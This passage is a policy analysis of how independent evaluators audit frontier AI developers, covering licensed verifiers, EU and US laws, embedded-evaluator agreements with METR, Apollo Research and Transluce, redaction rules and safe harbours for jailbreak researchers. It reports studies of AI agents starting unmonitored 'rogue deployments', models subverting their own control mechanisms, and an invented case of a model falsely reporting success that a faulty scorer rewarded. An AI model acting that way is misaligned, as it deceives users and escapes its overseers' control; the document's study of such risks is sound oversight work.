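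Supporters expect competition to improve the verifiers' methods. Fathom, which campaigns for this model, argues that the government doesn't have to set one testing method in law and can revoke the licence of any verifier whose work fails in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation says the bill draws on specialists' expertise and capacity while the Commerce Department sets the licensing criteria.

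The weak point is that developers would choose and pay their verifiers. Sexton warns that badly designed verifiers could become rubber stamps. A developer with several to choose from may prefer the one that asks for less, and verifiers know this. The threat of losing their licence gives verifiers a reason to be rigorous, but only if somebody notices poor work.

That might happen slowly. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a careful verifier's client has a 1% chance each year of a visible safety failure and a careless verifier's client has a 2% chance. Over five years, the chance of at least one such failure is about 5% for the careful verifier's client and about 10% (1 − 0.98^5) for the careless verifier's. About nine in ten careless verifiers would therefore get through five years without a visible failure, while some careful ones would have one, so outcomes alone are a poor way to judge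 verifiers when failures are rare.

Repeating some of the audits would reveal more. The bill would let the official order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, and Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor redo the work with the same access. If the two sets of findings disagree, the overseer learns of a problem before anyone is harmed.

The bill also defines adequate precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe. Two honest verifiers could examine the same evidence and disagree about that balance. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to fall short, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This rule discourages leniency, but it may also encourage verifiers to recommend every precaution they can think of.

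In return, verifiers would be almost immune from lawsuits over catastrophes. An injured person would have to prove wilful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence". Brundage and colleagues explain that some protection is sensible because auditors have far less money than developers and might refuse to examine the riskiest models if one lawsuit could ruin them. They also warn against a gap in which nobody is liable. The bill's clause protects only the verifier, so it doesn't create that gap by itself, but a careless verifier would have little to lose except its licence.

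Audits would be slow to start even after quick enactment. The department would have 180 days to write the rules. Once the first suitable verifier was licensed, the largest developers would have up to a year to hire one. If the department used all its time, none of them would have to do so for about 18 months. A single licensed verifier with spare capacity would be enough to start the one-year period, so several developers might at first have to share it, and one breach could then affect them all.

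Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to supervise the auditors of listed companies. The new body would be a nonprofit, so it could pay its staff more than a government agency could. It would set standards that a government has to approve, accredit auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation. To keep any one interest from controlling the body, the paper recommends that it have several sources of funding, that many of its board members come from outside AI and auditing, and that more than one government be able to appoint and remove board members.

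The proposal's contributors know the work well and have a stake in it, since they include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AVERI, which might all seek accreditation. But they recommend some rules that would inconvenience them, such as public registers of financial ties and waiting periods for people moving between developers and auditors. They also want researchers to find ways to fund auditors without relying on the company being audited.

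### What the law requires in December 2026

Most of these proposals are not law. The FRONTIER Act went to House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models. The code of practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply, adds a commitment to use independent outside evaluators. An evaluator qualifies if it has expertise in the relevant risk, experience testing models and suitable information security, and agrees to protect confidential information. The established evaluator easily meets these conditions. The university group has a good chance of meeting them if it works on the developer's systems.

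The code exempts a developer from using outside evaluators if its model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. A developer that finds nobody has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The developer initially judges who is qualified, although the Commission can question that judgement. After a release, signatories should give some outside evaluators free access and publish the criteria for choosing them.

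Illinois has gone furthest in the United States. SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to retain an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits begin in 2028. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not require such audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

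| Law or code | Status in December 2026 | What it requires of outside checks | Who picks the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | In use, for developers that sign | Qualified outside evaluators, with exceptions | The developer |
| EU AI Act | In force | Cooperation if the Commission orders an evaluation | The Commission |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; audits begin in 2028 | An independent compliance audit every year | The developer |
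| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A published account of how the developer approaches third-party assessment | The developer, if it uses one |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Disclosure, but no mandatory audit | The developer, if it uses one |

A compliance audit is narrower than an evaluation. If a developer's published safety framework promises weekly tests for dangerous abilities, an auditor can check whether the tests took place, but the audit may not establish whether the tests were good or whether the model deceives people.

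California's law requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, so the state can enforce a voluntary promise in that framework to use outside evaluators. This gives cautious developers a reason to promise little. The law also requires developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a model's most serious risks, so the public can at least see when none did.

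Congress could still undo the Illinois audit by passing the FRONTIER Act, which would override state laws that impose new duties on auditing, transparency and incident reporting, according to BillTrack50. The bill would replace the Illinois audit with an annual compliance audit for large developers, in addition to the licensed verifiers for the very largest. The compliance auditor would not need a licence, but it could not have a financial interest in the developer or charge a fee that depended on the result. The developer could insist that the auditor work on site and take no notes.

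### How neutral the candidates are

Judging by the car schemes, the questions to ask about a gatekeeper are who appoints it, who pays, who writes the criteria, who hears appeals and whether the company can add its own conditions. OpenAI's programme fails on every count, as might be expected when a company decides who may use its own product. The US framework does not depend on developers' money, but its criteria are unpublished and it has no appeals, so outsiders cannot check that it is fair.

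The EU's system for vetting researchers who seek platform data handles this best. Legislation sets the criteria, a public body applies them, and the platform can object only on two stated grounds. This limit on objections resembles the Fiat Chrysler ruling against extra conditions.

The FRONTIER Act is more mixed because it separates the power to license verifiers from the power to choose one, which would belong to the company whose product is in question. SERMI also has competing private inspectors that depend on fees, but they inspect the garage, and the manufacturer has no say in which inspector the garage uses. Massachusetts required an authorising body to have no affiliation with a manufacturer. A verifier could formally meet that test by sharing no owners or directors with developers, yet still get all its income from a few of them.

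A lawmaker could fix this fairly simply. Developers could pay a levy into a common fund, and the licensing body could assign each one a verifier from a list, for a fixed term and a fixed fee. A developer could reject a verifier that had a real conflict of interest, such as a contract to build a competing model, but would have to explain why. But a distant official might assign a weak verifier to a complicated case, and the developer might be the only one to notice.

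Every scheme should address appeals. The bill gives officials 30 days to rule on whether a developer has blacked out too much of a public report, but it has no comparable procedure for a verifier that thinks a security rule is too strict. The verifier can record the limit in its report or refer the matter to the Attorney General, who can seek up to $1 million for each day of a violation. A penalty that large is poorly suited to minor disputes, such as whether someone may bring a laptop into a room. A technical arbitrator who could rule within days would be more useful.

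### Where the comparison with car repair fails

A car's owner can authorise a repair because they own the car, but an AI model belongs to the developer, whose consent is in dispute. A neutral AI body would therefore have to decide whether an evaluation serves the public well enough to override the developer's objection. Only a law can give it the authority to make that political judgement.

Repair skills are also much more standardised than AI evaluation skills. NASTF doesn't require applicants to its register to prove they are good at programming keys, because a bad locksmith's failure is soon obvious when the car won't start. An evaluator that finds nothing may have examined a safe model or may have missed the fault, and its client can't easily tell which, so somebody has to judge its methods in advance. Experts still disagree about those methods, including whether tools that examine a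 model's internals find more than good prompting does. A gatekeeper that required today's preferred method could exclude a group that was about to improve on it.

The shortage of neutral judges may be the hardest difference to overcome. European countries could assign garage inspections to organisations that already inspected other things, under an existing international standard. Few people can yet judge an AI evaluation in depth, and many of them work or used to work for developers, own shares in them, or compete with the applicant. A rule that excluded them all would leave the decision to people who could check an applicant's finances but could not assess its research methods.

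A new body could limit the damage by splitting the work. Ordinary staff could check applicants' identity, security, funding and shareholdings against written rules, much as NASTF does, and finish within a couple of weeks. A small technical panel would judge only whether the proposed method could answer the research question. Its members would publish their ties, and none could rule on a case involving a former employer, a client or a direct competitor. The developer could raise a specific security threat but would have no vote.

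Under such a system, the university group could qualify to work on the developer's premises, with its donated credits publicly disclosed. The established evaluator could qualify too, as long as no one leading the project owned shares in the developer. The panel would have to learn from experience, so it should publish its reasons from the start and let refused applicants reapply with a better plan.

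## Writing the agreement for assessors inside the company

An evaluator that passes a gatekeeper's checks still has to sign an agreement with the developer, and what it can find out and publish depends on the terms. These terms matter most for embedded assessors, who work inside the developer's offices or systems and see much more than they are allowed to disclose.

The terms used to be strict. In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers, who needed its written approval before publishing anything. The contracts treated OpenAI's unreleased models, their outputs and the testers' own work as confidential. The contract terms were confidential too, so a tester that objected to a restriction might not have been free to describe it. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular had all published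 work after such a review, but readers could not tell what the review had removed.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR got looser terms for a pilot in early 2026, which it described that May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. They also gave it non-public information about what the models could do and how the companies used and monitored them. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small ones, but could not make them highly robust against security and monitoring.

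METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved what non-public information about itself METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it, so they did not control METR's conclusions.

Until a company approved any information for the report, it could also leave the pilot without METR telling anyone. Such exits can make an industry look safer than it is. Suppose 20 of 100 companies have a serious problem, and half of those 20 leave quietly after reading their private reports. Ten of the remaining 90 companies have a problem, so the public report would suggest a rate of 11% when the true rate is 20%. Readers of a report on four companies can't tell whether a fifth took part and left.

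METR was open about its compromises. It mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, so readers were not told that the companies had removed some interesting supporting details. METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. It acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had affected the terms and its later decisions, including how hard it resisted redactions.

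METR stood by its conclusions. Its frankness tells readers which way the pressure ran, though not what a less dependent evaluator would have written.

In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR had already tried to indicate each place where non-public evidence informed its conclusions. It could draw on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

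### The pledges and the agreements that followed

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding evaluators. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at his company. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that he made the promise amid public alarm after details of the Hugging Face attack emerged.

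Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that evaluators inside a company could watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions behind it and speak directly to employees. Anthropic conceded that nobody had yet set standards for what information embedded evaluators should get or how they should report their findings.

Anthropic gave six METR researchers access to its offices and internal tools in October. On 16 November OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table compares three of these agreements with the pilot from early 2026.

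| | METR's pilot with four developers | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risk from AI agents used inside the companies | Anthropic's models, safety practices and risk management | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Team and time | A one-month assessment period | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
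| Models and tools | The most capable internal models | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors use | Selected models, checkpoints and records | A handful of models, at least one of them for internal use only |
| Developer's power over the report | Approves non-public information | Can require redactions in preset categories | Can request redactions; must attest to what staff say | Can request redactions; bars results on internal-only models |
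| What the evaluator may reveal about limits | Redactions that it considers highly relevant | Whether it thinks a redaction is justified | How redactions and refused attestations affect its conclusions | What it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions |

### Scope

A scope clause is easiest to enforce if it names a claim. According to Constantin, the principles OpenAI published on 22 September define a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test. Whoever makes the claim should state which risks and circumstances it covers, what it assumes and where it stops holding. A safety case is a structured argument, built from such claims, that the company is managing a risk adequately.

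OpenAI asked Apollo Research to assess four claims about subversion, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or control mechanisms. OpenAI claims that training did not encourage subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and reasoning behind it would be detectable.

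METR's assignment at OpenAI covers misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for its results. The subject is narrow, but Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's promise that METR would set its own priorities within the agreed access and revise its searches and experiments as it went. This flexibility suits a search for hidden behaviour. In October, after a three-week test, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its models, and the two organisations have preliminarily agreed on another assessment of it.

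Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests measure deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits how it is scored instead of doing the task. It could find that a deception test is badly designed without learning whether the model deceives anyone.

Goodfire's researchers will analyse models' internals to help OpenAI monitor and correct training. Their main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Such work can make models safer, but it gives outsiders less of a check on OpenAI's claims.

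The dispute over scope continued after the evaluators signed. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the project. According to Alex Meinke, who leads research at Apollo, OpenAI took the job to include only a single part of how it trained a single model. Even before this complaint, Apollo had said that the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety research group, thought the limits could prevent a definitive result.

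In its description, OpenAI promised Apollo access to selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems, and researchers who could supply context. The words "selected" and "relevant" allow much less access than Apollo may have expected, so both sides could believe they are following the agreement.

The difference greatly affects what Apollo can conclude. Suppose a model went through five stages of training, and one of them rewarded it for hiding its mistakes. An evaluator that can examine only one stage, chosen at random, has a 20% chance of examining that one. If it finds nothing, it can say that the stage it examined seems clean, but it has hardly tested the claim that training as a whole did not encourage subversion. The agreement should therefore list the models and stages the evaluator can examine, and the report's conclusion should cover only those.

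Assessors' access needs also change during a project. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, which requests OpenAI declined, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason to think before refusing.

### Which systems and which staff

Apollo Research argued in September that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. An evaluator has to see records and talk to people to learn whether the company's monitors cover every place where staff use the model, and what the company does when a monitor raises an alarm, because it can't learn either from the model.

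Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the broader one on paper. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that METR's team gets internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This applies the idea of parity to only one group of employees. An engineer who trains models might still see things that neither the risk assessors nor METR would.

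At OpenAI, assessors may get source code, training and test data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. That is much more than outside testers usually had in 2025. But Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and other critics say the same of the whole programme.

Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors may talk freely only to staff on a pre-approved list. If anyone else contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Von Arx said that employees help outside researchers by telling them what they are missing.

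The restriction on employees makes this harder, because an evaluator often doesn't know in advance who has the missing information. The person who noticed a strange training result may be a junior engineer whom nobody thought to put on the list. An evaluator with access to Slack might find that engineer's message and ask to speak to them, but otherwise has to depend on the people OpenAI chose.

OpenAI replied to NPR that nobody had yet set standards for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list and can ask the company for formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the access was deep and covered the tools and models most important for assessing key safety claims.

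A developer has ordinary reasons to keep assessors out of its message system, which holds customers' details, legal advice and gossip as well as safety discussions. Those reasons would justify limiting assessors to certain channels, but they are weaker grounds for excluding them altogether when the claim being assessed is about how the company responded to warnings.

Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI held them voluntarily and because the evaluators and their questions are good, but he concludes that they do not meet Altman's pledge of 12 September. OpenAI did not mention that pledge when it presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The pilots may well satisfy the accord, which asks for less than Altman promised. But the evaluators had only selected resources and approved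 contacts, and no internal messages. An employee gets more access than that, so OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise, though the pilots could still lead it to do so.

### The dismissals of October

On 9 October, four weeks after Altman's pledge and more than five weeks before the pilots, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) includes both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

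The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. NPR reports that he had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. They also worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. After the November announcement, Korbak called Altman's words "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

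Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A researcher may have a duty to talk to an evaluator and still share something the company's rules forbid. A company may enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who embarrass it. The dates show only that the dismissals were not a response to how the pilots went, since the pilots came later.

The case does show that an employee who deals with evaluators can face a serious personal risk when the limits on sharing are in dispute. Other employees know this, and some may protect themselves by giving assessors short answers. An agreement can reduce the problem by stating what staff may share, on which systems, and whom they can ask when they are unsure. The company could also promise in the agreement not to punish employees for good-faith answers within those limits. Anthropic's encouragement to share information with METR is helpful,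 but employees who depend on their jobs would probably prefer a written promise.

### Workplace, money and conflicts of interest

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR's team equipment and workspace, and that OpenAI will do the same for Transluce. Transluce may run some of its own tools and tests on the available models. Without a clause allowing this, an evaluator might have to rely on the tests whose quality is in question.

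Payment arrangements vary. In 2025 OpenAI offered to pay all its outside assessors, some of whom declined, and said that no payment depended on an assessment's results. Transluce and its staff accept no money for the pilot, though OpenAI pays for computing. Refusing a fee removes one source of pressure, but Transluce still needs OpenAI's consent for the fuller assessment it hopes to carry out in early 2027.

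Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Its partnership with Accenture will test how strictly it applies this rule. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, and Accenture's business includes helping clients deploy AI, which could give it an interest in reassuring results. Goodfire, which will assess OpenAI, also turned down the idea of being bought by OpenAI for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites.

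OpenAI's protocols provide for conflict disclosure and cooling-off periods. OpenAI also reviews and approves each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest concerns. These are reasonable grounds, though a company could use "confidentiality" to keep out someone who had criticised it. The agreement should require the company to name the ground for each rejection, and should let the evaluator publish how many of its staff the company rejected.

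### Disputes

Transluce has the clearest published procedure for disputes. It first takes disagreements about access, redactions or other conditions to its contact at OpenAI. It can then take them to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that is independent of the company's management. If that process isn't enough, Transluce can raise its concerns with the committee directly.

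The committee can overrule an executive who finds a request inconvenient, which is an advantage over appealing to the manager who refused it. But the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance, and its members may want to protect the organisation's reputation.

Delays in resolving disputes are likely to cause more trouble. If the contact, the executives and the committee each took a week to consider a dispute, it would last for half of a six-week pilot. The agreement should set a deadline of a day or two for each step, or extend the project by however long the dispute lasts. Both sides could also name an arbitrator before the work starts.

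### What the developer may remove

The agreements no longer require the developer to approve the whole report, but they let it remove facts. OpenAI's September principles also give developers time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could use, but less sense for a finding about the past, such as a missed warning, because there is nothing to fix.

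Anthropic has no veto over METR's publications. According to Сизов, Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow, preset categories, which include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, provided it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

Three weeks after Anthropic announced these terms, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) described a much broader right for Anthropic to redact any non-public information from that assessment. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The two descriptions may refer to different agreements, since METR limits its account to that one assessment. Readers should therefore check the terms that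 applied to a particular report rather than rely on the developer's general announcement.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could accelerate other AI developers. That reason could be commercial or about safety, because a rival that learned how to speed up its research would probably build powerful models sooner. The redactions also seriously limited outside review. METR reported that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Other experts could have proposed a better interpretation if METR had been able to publish the evidence, but without it they have to rely on METR's judgement.

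METR used the rights it had to include a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said that this table and other notes in the report covered every redaction important to its conclusions, but it found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what had been redacted.

Apollo Research considers the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency", an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

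Under a separate rule, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake or an assessor's misunderstanding, and a careful evaluator would want to confirm what an employee said anyway.

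Employees who talk to an assessor are harder to protect when the assessor's access is narrow. An assessor who can read messages and meeting notes can often use them to confirm what an engineer said. Without that access, the assessor has to request an attestation from OpenAI, which means telling the company what needs to be confirmed. If only a few approved employees know about the subject, the company can probably guess which of them talked. An employee who remembers the October dismissals may therefore decide not to talk.

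### An unfavourable finding

An invented example shows how these rules combine. Six assessors work at a developer under terms like Apollo's. They check the claim that training did not reward the model for deceiving users and conclude that the claim is false.

The assessors found the problem in records from an unreleased checkpoint. In 300 cases the model had failed a programming task but told the user it had succeeded, and the scoring program had given it full marks in 240 of them. An internal document explained why the program made this mistake, and an engineer on the approved list told the assessors that the training team had known about the fault for two months. The assessors then tested the released version of the model on 500 tasks it could not complete, and it falsely claimed success on 30.

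The assessors show the developer a draft. The developer corrects the scoring program, which benefits everyone who will use the next model. It then asks the assessors to redact the training figures and the internal document, which would reveal how it scores its models. It can't ask them to remove the conclusion just because it is embarrassing. It also declines to confirm the engineer's statement, saying only that it doesn't comment on internal discussions. The assessors look for a dated record that would prove the point independently, but find none in the records they can see.

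| Evidence | What the rules allow | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| 240 of 300 false reports got full marks | Redaction of confidential figures | That training rewarded deception, but not how often |
| The document about the scoring program | Redaction of the document | That a document supported the conclusion |
| The engineer's statement | No publication without attestation or independent proof | That the developer declined to attest to something relevant |
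| 30 false claims in 500 tasks | Publication, because anyone can test the released model | The full result |

The published passage might read:

> Training rewarded the model for deceiving users in some programming tasks. The developer has corrected the fault. At the developer's request, this report omits the records that best support the finding, so readers cannot judge how common the problem was. The developer also declined to attest to information about when it learned of the fault, and the assessors draw no conclusion about that. In a separate test, the released model falsely claimed success on 30 of 500 tasks it had failed.

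A reader would learn that the developer's claim was wrong, which is more than the 2025 contracts guaranteed. But the same passage could describe a scoring program that rewarded three false reports out of 300, a much smaller failing. The reader also couldn't tell a company that ignored a warning for two months from one that discovered the fault along with the assessors.

The final test becomes more important because other people can repeat it. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, made a related point about Anthropic's arrangement, saying that repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access. But the final test shows only how the released model behaves and doesn't prove that the scoring fault caused the behaviour.

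The two sides could improve the passage by agreeing on a rule for making figures approximate instead of deleting them. From "most of several hundred cases", readers would learn that the fault was common, but rivals would learn almost nothing about the scoring program. For the engineer's statement, the developer could let a board committee or an agreed arbitrator read the relevant messages and attest only to the date the team first discussed the fault.

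The result would be different under the other agreements. Transluce's agreement bars it from publishing results about internal-only models, so the public would probably read only about the test of the released model. The complete findings would still reach the Safety and Security Committee, which could act on them. Under the terms Anthropic announced in October, METR could probably publish the training figures, because they don't clearly belong to any category named in the announcement. METR could also say if it disagreed with a redaction.

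### Ending the agreement

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the daily work, but METR is at Anthropic by agreement, whereas a bank can't send its examiners away.

An agreement therefore has to cover what happens if one side wants to stop early. The silent exit in METR's first pilot was understandable when the process was new and four companies had to be persuaded to join. In a later agreement, it would undo much of the protection in the publication clauses, because a developer that could not block an unfavourable report could still end the project a week before the report was due. Transluce's published terms do not mention early termination.

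A better clause would let either side end the work with notice, and let both say publicly that it had ended and who ended it. The evaluator would keep the right to publish what it had already found, under the same redaction rules. The developer could still cut off access at once after a security breach, since that would stop further work without cancelling the report.

The duty of confidentiality lasts longer than the project. Under one of the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, the duty ends two years after OpenAI shares the information, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential as long as they are trade secrets. If a similar clause applied to the current pilots, an assessor who learned of an ignored warning in December 2026 could not describe it until December 2028, when OpenAI would probably have replaced the model several times.

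## Access for researchers who have no agreement with the developer

A researcher who has no agreement with a developer can still buy an account and test the public model. If the university group that wanted to read activations never gets permission, its four members can open ordinary accounts to test the claim that the model doesn't deceive its users. Unlike embedded assessors, they don't have to show anyone a draft. But they have only black-box access, the terms of service forbid some of the tests they need, and the developer can close their accounts.

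### Testing from an ordinary account

Researchers have to put a model under pressure to find out whether pressure makes it misbehave. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explained that the main developers' usage policies prohibited much of this work in early 2024. The policies banned jailbreaks and other ways of bypassing a model's safety measures, and made no clear exception for research.

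Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest work. They withheld most details to protect the people involved, but they describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author. Southen had helped show that Midjourney's image generator had a plagiarism problem, and the company repeatedly suspended him without warning or explanation. Suspended users got no refunds, so the cost could soon reach hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. Midjourney also warned in its terms that if users knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

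The fear of losing an account also affects researchers who never lose one. Some waited to see what happened to others, chose milder subjects or shared findings only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations among the paper's authors and their colleagues, so it can't show how common the problem was. It leaves out anyone who gave up altogether, which would understate the harm, but the paper also reports that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax.

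An ordinary account has scientific drawbacks too. Suppose a research group runs 3,000 queries and finds no failures, but the developer updates the model halfway through. Only 1,500 of the queries apply to the new version, so by the 3/n rule, the highest failure rate the group can't rule out rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. If the developer then withdraws the old version, nobody can repeat the first half of the test.

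Two American laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they were given. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Lawyers can argue about whether a cleverly worded prompt counts as unauthorised access or circumvention. In its copyright dispute with *The New York Times*, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into ChatGPT amounted to hacking.

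The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and a study of whether a model is biased or deceptive may not count as security research.

### The safe harbour proposed in 2024

Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two voluntary promises. One, the legal promise, is not to sue researchers who act in good faith. The developer would treat their work as authorised under the computer misuse law, bring no claim under section 1201, and waive any terms of service that forbid the research. If someone else sued a researcher, the developer would make it known that the work was done in good faith. In return, researchers would test only the systems in scope, avoid harming users or their privacy, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period,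 usually 90 days.

A promise not to sue doesn't stop an automated system from closing an account, so the paper also proposes a technical safe harbour. The developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers' accounts, and would restore any it wrongly suspended.

Both promises depend on who judges good faith. Anthropic and Meta already had safe harbours for security research, but the companies kept "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher qualified. Under the proposal, legal protection would depend on what the researcher did, and the researcher could defend that conduct in court.

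Disputes over researchers' accounts need a quicker solution. A trusted university or nonprofit could authorise researchers in advance, as the University of Michigan did for studies of Meta's social media data. That institution would be responsible for any misuse of the access keys it issued. Alternatively, researchers could register their plans, including their affiliation, timetable and any forbidden topics they meant to explore. If the developer's system flagged an account, staff would compare its activity with the plan. A researcher who still lost the account could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, who might have 30 days to decide.

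One of the registration scheme's tests is whether the researcher belongs to a recognised institution, so an independent artist like Southen would probably fail. The university group would pass, but if the developer is about to replace the model, the group might lose interest in it before a 30-day appeal ends.

Companies also can't waive criminal law. In some places, generating certain kinds of image is illegal even for testers, and only governments can change that. Their proposals on security research vary widely in scope. According to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026), the defence in a planned reform of the UK's computer misuse law would cover only 300 of 69,600 researchers. *Policy Pulse* describes a draft that Latvia published in July 2026 as protecting researchers based on the outcome of their work, not their intentions. The draft would apply only to systems of organisations that the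 country's cybersecurity law regulates.

### What developers offered

For their 2024 paper, Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers.

| Developer | Access beyond outputs | Programme for researchers | Legal safe harbour | Appeal against enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Scores for the five likeliest next tokens | Yes | Security and academic safety research | Yes |
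| Google | None | None | None | No |
| Anthropic | None | Limited early access | Security research, at its own discretion | No |
| Inflection | None | None | None | Yes |
| Meta | Downloadable weights | Through the weights | Security research, at its own discretion | No |
| Midjourney | None | None | None | Yes |
| Cohere | None | None | None, but it allowed attacks that testers reported immediately | No |

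OpenAI's entry was new. The company had added "academic model safety research" to its safe harbour in January 2024 after reading a draft of the paper, though the authors thought the scope was still ambiguous. In June, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) still accused AI companies of implicitly threatening to ban people who exposed safety flaws.

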